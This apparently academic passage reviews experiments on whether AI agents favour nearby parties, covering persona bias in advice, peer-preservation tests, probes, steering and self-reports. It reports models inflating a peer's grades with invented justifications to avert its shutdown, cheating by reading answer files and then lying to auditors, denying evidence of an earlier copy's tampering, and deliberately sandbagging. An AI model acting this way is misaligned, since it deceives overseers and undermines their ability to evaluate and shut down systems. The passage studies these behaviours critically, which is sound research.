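An agent can also favour those near it by believing them. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a multiple-choice question and a persona, such as a software engineer who values evidence. Two other agents, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona, then recommended different answers. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, all well behind the current best.

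The researchers first had both advisers recommend wrong answers. For questions the agent had answered correctly on its own, they measured how much more often it switched to the answer of the adviser whose persona was more like its own than to the other adviser's. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, the difference for GPT-4o was 4.3 percentage points when the advisers' personas were almost equally similar to its own, and 20.8 points when one was nearly identical and the other unrelated.

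They then had one adviser give the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions each model answered correctly when the gap in similarity was largest.

| Model | Both advisers wrong | Only the dissimilar adviser right | Only the similar adviser right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 58.0 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5 | 60.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 49.8 | 86.1 |

A correct answer from the similar adviser raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 by 25 to 34 points, while one from the dissimilar adviser had little or no effect. When the gap in similarity was smallest, GPT-4o's accuracy was about the same whichever adviser was right, at 72 or 73 per cent.

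Lei and colleagues conclude that loyalty to the group overrides the truth, citing evidence that the bias shrank towards zero when they removed the personas and that it also appeared in questions with no definite answer. But a persona can indicate expertise as well as identity. In their sample prompt, the similar adviser is a data scientist who emphasises analytical thinking, and the dissimilar one is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. An agent that wants the right answer has some reason to trust the data scientist on a technical question, and removing the personas also removes the information about expertise. The agents favoured similar advisers more in subjects they found harder, which is consistent with loyalty under strain but equally consistent with seeking expert help when they need it.

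The effect was much smaller when the agent heard from only one adviser. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer on MMLU-Pro 38.3 per cent of the time when it came from a similar adviser and 30.8 per cent when it came from a dissimilar one. An instruction to ignore similarity and judge only the facts reduced the bias more than two elaborate reasoning procedures did. This suggests that the bias is a default the models can set aside, though an obedient agent would follow the instruction even if it did give similar agents extra weight.

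"Truth or Tribe" has a clear aim, correct answers, and a clear baseline. To meet the third requirement, the researchers would have to remove the link between similarity and expertise. They could, for instance, tell the agent that each adviser had answered 80 of the last 100 such questions correctly, then ask how often it expects each to be right. Even so, the result would concern whom the agent believes, and an agent can trust its neighbours too much while still weighing everyone's welfare equally.

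### Protecting familiar colleagues

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests of whether AI models would protect another model from shutdown without being asked to. Each model had to evaluate another model's work or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect the other model at least some of the time.

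Of the ways models protected a peer from shutdown, inflating its grades was the closest to everyday favouritism. In one task, a model marked 20 answers by a peer whose work was too poor to pass, and some models raised the marks enough to keep the peer above the shutdown threshold. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right. Models also resisted the shutdown in other ways, some covert. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused to do the task.

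Nearness in this study means a history of working together. Company files or a memory summary described the relationship and gave it a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models protected even the peers with the lowest score, but they protected trusted peers more. Only that extra protection is local focus. The protection that even the lowest-scored peers received looks more like a general reluctance to see any agent shut down.

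A grader who cares only about the company could also produce this difference. A peer with a trust score of 9.5 has been useful, so the grader may want to keep it, or may treat 20 bad answers as unrepresentative. To rule this out, the files would have to show that the peer had been pleasant to the grader but of no use to anyone else, and that its replacement would serve customers better.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team does not know why the models behave this way. Possible explanations they list include role-playing, patterns in training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. Researchers at Google DeepMind had earlier traced much of models' apparent self-protection to prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Song said her team's prompts contained no such language, which makes that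 explanation less likely here.

### A human colleague in place of an AI one

A 2026 replication tested another candidate, loyalty to fellow AIs. It kept the history of collaboration the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave a low score. It found no significant difference between how much the four tested models protected the AI and the human.

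To check that the models had registered the change, a second model read each grader's report and judged whether it was about a person or an AI system. It answered "a person" in 99.8 to 100 per cent of runs in the human version, and "an AI" in 95.7 to 99.7 per cent in the AI version. This check comes closer to meeting the fourth requirement than anything in the other studies, but it shows only that the models identified whom they were grading, not that they believed anyone would really lose a job.

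The result is evidence against loyalty to AI as such. It doesn't show that the two effects are equal, because the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference. The replicators report 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. If about half of runs involve misconduct, comparing two sets of 50 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of roughly 27 percentage points. Pooling the combinations would help, but an equivalence test would be better.

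The replicators reran the original experiments and confirmed that protection generally rose with the quality of the relationship in five models, though the size of the effect was less stable. Their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the published ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with its unchanged set-up and also got results that differed from the published ones, so the model behind Google's interface may have changed.

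More reasoning increased the protective behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, so unthinking habit alone does not explain it in every model. The smallest model in a family of Qwen models opened the memory file describing its relationship with the peer in only about 46 per cent of runs. Adding a one-sentence reminder raised that figure to 99 per cent. If the replicators had not checked whether the model opened the file, they might have concluded that it was indifferent to the relationship when it did not know about it.

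In both versions of the experiment, the model chooses between protecting a colleague and following its instructions. Nobody far away visibly loses when it protects the colleague, so there is no competing beneficiary. The original team has since tried a forced choice between an AI peer and a human partner, which is closer to a test of local focus. A full test would also vary how much the peer and the partner each stood to lose.

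### Combining the designs

With a few changes, Chen's set-up could provide most of a full test. The tester would tell each agent that the aim is the highest total for all eight members of the society, that this is the final round, and that nobody will learn what the agent chose. The agent would then divide ten tokens between an insider and an outsider and could not keep any. Each token would be worth 1 point to the insider and either 1.25 or 2 points to the outsider. Before dividing the tokens, the agent would state what a token is worth to each recipient and whether any rounds remain.

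The tester would repeat this once after a polarised script and once after an egalitarian one. Suppose the partial agent has an ω of 1.5 and the conformist copies whatever it has seen its group do.

| Script and value of a token to the outsider | Impartial agent | Partial agent (ω = 1.5) | Conformist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised, 1.25 points | Outsider | Insider | Insider |
| Egalitarian, 1.25 points | Outsider | Insider | Even split |
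| Polarised, 2 points | Outsider | Outsider | Insider |
| Egalitarian, 2 points | Outsider | Outsider | Even split |

The impartial agent responds to neither change, the partial agent only to the value of a token, and the conformist only to the script. A real agent may combine these responses, and its ω would then be higher after the polarised script than after the egalitarian one. To account for obedience, the tester should also run a version that gives the same facts but omits the aim.

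## What an agent's internals and explanations can add

Even a well-designed behavioural test can leave a tester unsure whether an agent favours the near district for its patients' sake, out of habit or because of a mistaken belief. If the agent is an AI, the tester can also record the activity inside its neural network as it decides, alter that activity, and read or ask for its reasons. These methods are more useful for checking whether the agent understood the test than for distinguishing instrumental local focus from terminal partiality, which none of them can yet do.

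### Reading a network's activity

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from these numbers. To build one for "the near road is flooded", a tester would run the agent on thousands of scenarios, record the activations, label each scenario as flooded or not, and fit the classifier to most of them. The tester would then use the remaining scenarios to measure how well the probe works on new cases.

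An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the agent's internals, but not that the agent uses it, let alone that the agent values anything for its own sake.

Information can be present in a model's activations for trivial reasons. If the prompt says the near road is flooded, some trace of this will almost certainly appear in the activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that in a deterministic model the full input constrains all later activity, so a probe can show how the model has organised the input but can't reveal anything absent from it. A tester should therefore check whether the probe does better than a classifier that sees only the prompt's text.

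The agent also does not necessarily use the information a probe can read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in the final layer of image models that count objects, probes could read the count from the activity at the objects' positions, but replacing that activity did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing it did change the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count.

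### A signal for what a model prefers

A probe for a model's preferences is the closest that researchers have come to reading its values. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000. They fitted a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes, and trained a probe to predict these utilities from the models' activations.

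On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, better than those of a probe trained on a separate text model's activations. When a prompt told the model that it adored cheese, the probe gave tasks about cheese higher scores. Across such prompts, the changes in score closely matched the changes in the model's choices.

In the medicine example, a probe like this would give the near trip a high score in both kinds of agent before the flood. The score combines what an option is worth in itself with the value of what it is expected to lead to. A high score could therefore come from concern for the near patients, the better road or the truck that the near clinic will lend.

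The tester would still have to remove the instrumental reasons for going near. The probe could then provide a switching point that doesn't rely on the agent's choice in the test. The tester would raise the chance of a far delivery until the probe gave both trips the same score, then compare that chance with the one at which the agent actually switched. A large difference might mean that the agent was choosing strategically. But the probe is trained on the agent's own choices, so if the agent also chose strategically in the training cases, the probe would learn the wrong preferences.

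### Changing the activity

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a piece of information by changing its activations and observing the effect. They either add a chosen pattern, called a direction, to the activations (steering) or copy activations from one run into another (activation patching).

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the activations for the first task and subtracting it from those for the second. Gemma chose the first task about 1 per cent of the time at the strongest negative setting and about 99 per cent of the time at the strongest positive one. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the signal influences Gemma's choices.

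In the medicine example, a tester could run the agent once with the near road open and once with it flooded, then copy the activations for the road's description from the flooded run into the open-road run. If the agent now goes far, it was using the information about the road. This wouldn't reveal what the agent values, because a partial agent also uses that information and will go far if the flood is bad enough.

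Another method is to remove a property from the activations and see whether behaviour changes. Suppose a tester removes all information about which district is near, and the agent stops favouring the near district. Nearness was influencing the choice, but an impartial agent might have been using it as a sign of a reliable road.

A probe doesn't necessarily show where to intervene, either. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the direction that best detects a concept with the one that best changes the model's behaviour. In one set of tests on truthfulness and sentiment, the two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into features and ranked them twice, by how much a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected whether the model answered "true" or "false". Many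 of the features the probe relied on seemed to have little effect on the answer.

Steering can also make an agent behave unnaturally. *Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that a small push changes a model's preferences roughly in proportion to its strength, while a large one moves the activations outside their normal range and the effect breaks down. Even a push that leaves the text coherent can have side effects. Steering Gemma along the direction that controlled its choice of task also overrode its refusals of harmful requests. If a tester steered an agent away from the near district, its new choice might reflect a general change in what it was willing to do, and tell the tester little about how the unaltered agent weighs the two districts.

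### An agent and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined probes with a behavioural test similar to making near help useless. Their agent, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B, moved one square at a time through a grid towards a goal. The prompt included the whole grid and an instruction to take as few steps as possible.

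In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent had to collect a key to open it. A second version kept the key but removed the door. In a third, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The researchers compared this third version with the same grids without the key. They ran about 100 attempts in each condition.

| | Key opens a door | Key but no door | Two paths, key on one | Two paths, no key |
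|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Average share of moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |

Without a door, the agent usually ignored the key, but 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. With two paths, it picked up the key about two thirds of the time, compared with about half if it had chosen a path at random. Arghal and colleagues conclude that goal-like objects can distract the agent even when they serve no purpose.

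The pull towards the key seems weak, and the evidence for it has gaps. Some wrong moves would head towards the key by chance, so the 75 per cent needs to be compared with a baseline. Taking the path with the key had no disadvantage, so that choice was a tie-break, like choosing who gets a fixed number of equally useful doses. The agent might also have preferred the same path without the key. The drop in success from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent is about four attempts, which could easily be chance.

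Some of the pickups could also come from following an instruction that no longer applied. The prompt still included the rule that the agent had to pick up the key before it could open a door, even when there was no door.

The probes recovered a rough map of the grid. Given the activations and the coordinates of a square, a probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A small neural network used as the probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and up to 75.7 per cent on grids 11 squares wide, where a simpler linear probe was right 39.1 per cent of the time. The neural network probe usually found the goal but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Another decoder predicted the agent's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

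None of this explains the attraction to the key. The researchers trained the map probe on grids without keys, and "key" wasn't one of the labels it could assign. They conjecture that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games, which would make the attraction something like a cached policy. A probe that could detect keys would show only that the model had noticed one. Changing the prompt would be more informative. If the agent lost interest once the key had an unfamiliar name and the instructions about doors were gone, the attraction probably came from learned associations or misplaced obedience.

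The study also shows that a successful probe can be hard to turn into a successful intervention. In preliminary patching experiments, the researchers moved the agent or the goal and copied the resulting activations into a run on the original grid, or the reverse. Although the probes could read the map from a single layer, patching any one of the tested layers alone changed the model's move in none of 456 runs. Patching all layers at once did change it.

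### Agents whose ω is known

A probe for terminal partiality would have to learn from agents whose ω is known, and nobody knows the ω of an ordinary language model. One solution is to train agents to have particular values of ω.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did something similar with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five ways, including size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character random weights for the five attributes of its options and trained the models on 50 of its choices without stating the weights. On new choices, the weights implied by the models' decisions correlated with the assigned ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

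A tester could train copies of a model on choices between near and far districts, using an ω of 1 for some copies and 1.3, 2 or 3 for others. Because training won't reproduce these values exactly, the tester would measure each copy's ω from its switching point and use that as the label. The tester would then fit a probe to some of the copies and test it on the rest, using new places and goods.

The probe might succeed just by detecting how strongly a copy prefers the near trip. To check for this, the tester could compare an impartial copy that has a 0.9 chance of a near delivery with a partial copy (ω = 1.3) that has a chance of about 0.69. Both value the near trip at 0.9, so a probe that can still tell them apart must be detecting something other than the strength of that preference. It could be detecting only the stated odds, so the tester should also vary the odds among copies with the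 same ω.

A bigger problem is that the labels may be wrong. A copy trained on a partial agent's choices might instead learn to overestimate the good of near deliveries, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the tester can't determine which it learned from its choices alone. The tester could deliberately train some copies to hold the mistaken belief and check whether the probe separates them from the others, but would need evidence besides their choices that the training had instilled that belief.

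Success on trained copies might not carry over to an agent that became partial in some other way. Plunkett and colleagues' weights belonged to characters the models were playing, and a probe trained on such cases might detect what a character wants rather than what the model itself would pursue. Gilg and colleagues trained a preference probe on Gemma's default assistant persona and tested it while Gemma played an "evil" one. The two personas' preferences were slightly opposed, with a correlation of −0.15, yet the probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's preferences at 0.24. Some of the signal therefore carried over, though the correlation was far below the 0.87 for the default persona.

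### Asking the agent for its reasons

Plunkett and colleagues tested their trained models' self-reports rather than probes. They asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute, in a separate conversation that didn't include its earlier choices. The reports correlated with the weights implied by those choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before the training, the models' answers were almost unrelated to those weights, so common-sense guesses about the weights can't explain the result.

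Training the models to report some of their weights accurately raised the correlations for other characters to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved their reports about preferences the researchers hadn't trained into them. But even a correlation of 0.75 leaves almost half the variation in the weights unexplained, so such a report would be a poor way to tell an ω of 1.3 from an ω of 1. The researchers caution that the models may have learned to describe their preferences correctly without examining their own processing.

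Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can be informative, but Plunkett and colleagues note that it doesn't always reflect the factors that guide the answer. They also report a widespread view that training leading models directly on their chains of thought is unsafe because it could encourage deception. For example, a model penalised for writing "our own district comes first" might stop writing it but still favour that district.

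Written reasons can also mislead readers about which motive matters most. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, an open model, to improve an email seeking investment. The company's files revealed that its main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling material, the rate fell to 35 per cent. Stating that investors faced no risk, or that the company's work was lawful, lowered the original rate by only about 10 percentage points.

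Yet when Kimi had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law in nearly every case, and ethics in 84 per cent. When it had to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, and this ranking matched the experimental results better. A tester studying local focus should ask the agent to rank its reasons, and treat the ranking as a hypothesis to test by removing each reason.

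The same post reports that a model judged its own cheating more leniently after a run than in a new conversation. In Aditya and Gerson's guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a secret number, with hints that were wrong 30 per cent of the time. It cheated in 76.8 per cent of runs by reading the answer from a file. When the researchers asked after such runs whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When they showed it a record of a run or a description of the task in a new conversation and asked about the solution, it never said yes.

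Aditya and Gerson think the model had rationalised its cheating, since it could evidently recognise the act as illegitimate. With only 20 first-person answers, the true rate of "yes" could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 per cent, but the gap is still large. The cause is less certain, as the model may have persuaded itself during the run or been defending its work. In a separate check, the researchers posed as auditors without access to the logs and warned that illegitimate solutions meant disqualification. In 4 of 20 cases, the model falsely claimed to have found the number by searching for it.

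*Model Incrimination*, a paper on diagnosing motives, attributes the model's shortcuts to a preference for less effort. It also argues that the model doesn't believe it is defying the user, but acknowledges that other possible explanations limit confidence in this.

A tester could ask an agent whether delivering to the nearer district was the best choice for patients in both districts, then show the record to a fresh copy of the agent as someone else's decision and ask the same question. If the agent defends the choice but the copy disagrees, the tester should give the agent's defence less weight. The disagreement wouldn't identify the motive, because an agent might defend the choice whether the cause was partiality, habit or error.

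Researchers can also test whether the reasoning influences the action. In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted to tampering with an evaluation. R1 then often denied having seen anything suspicious. In its reasoning, it frequently mentioned that it and the earlier copy were the same model. When the researchers regenerated the reasoning, rejecting every new sentence that mentioned this, the rate of deception fell from 46.9 to 33.0 per cent. Those sentences contributed to the deception but accounted for less than a third of it. A tester could reject sentences about the agent's own district in the same way and measure whether its actions change.

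### Checking whether the test worked

Internal activity and written reasoning are most useful now for checking whether the agent registered the changed facts. In the email experiment, telling Kimi that disclosure would seriously damage the company left its rate of warnings almost unchanged, at 64 per cent. Kimi's reasoning often referred to the added sentence, so it had evidently registered the harm to the company and warned the investors anyway.

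Reasoning can also show that an agent read a fact but didn't interpret it as the tester intended. Aditya and Gerson ran a sandbagging test in which R1 deliberately failed arithmetic questions. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that they wanted to measure its maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9 per cent of runs. In many of these, it acknowledged the sentence but reasoned that it should still score low because of a separate file describing the consequences of a high score. An agent might similarly mention the flood but assume that somebody had repaired the road.

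When the agent writes little, a tester can use a probe to make a similar check. In Arghal and colleagues' study, an average of 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map decoded from the model's activations. Some apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were. But the decoded map was imperfect, and most of the moves that looked wrong on it were right on the real grid. Before using a probe to check whether the agent had registered the flood, a tester should confirm that the probe works on scenarios where the agent's answers and choices make its beliefs clear.

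The tester can look for suspicion of a test in the same ways. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that merely notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test measures and changes its behaviour to suit. In fewer than 10 per cent of runs of the email experiment, Kimi said it might be in a test, and it behaved almost identically in those runs and the others. This suggests it was only noticing the artificial setting. A probe trained on known tests and ordinary conversations might detect unstated suspicion, but it could also learn only what test prompts look like. To rule that out, the tester would need to try it on realistic tests and on ordinary work that looks like a test.
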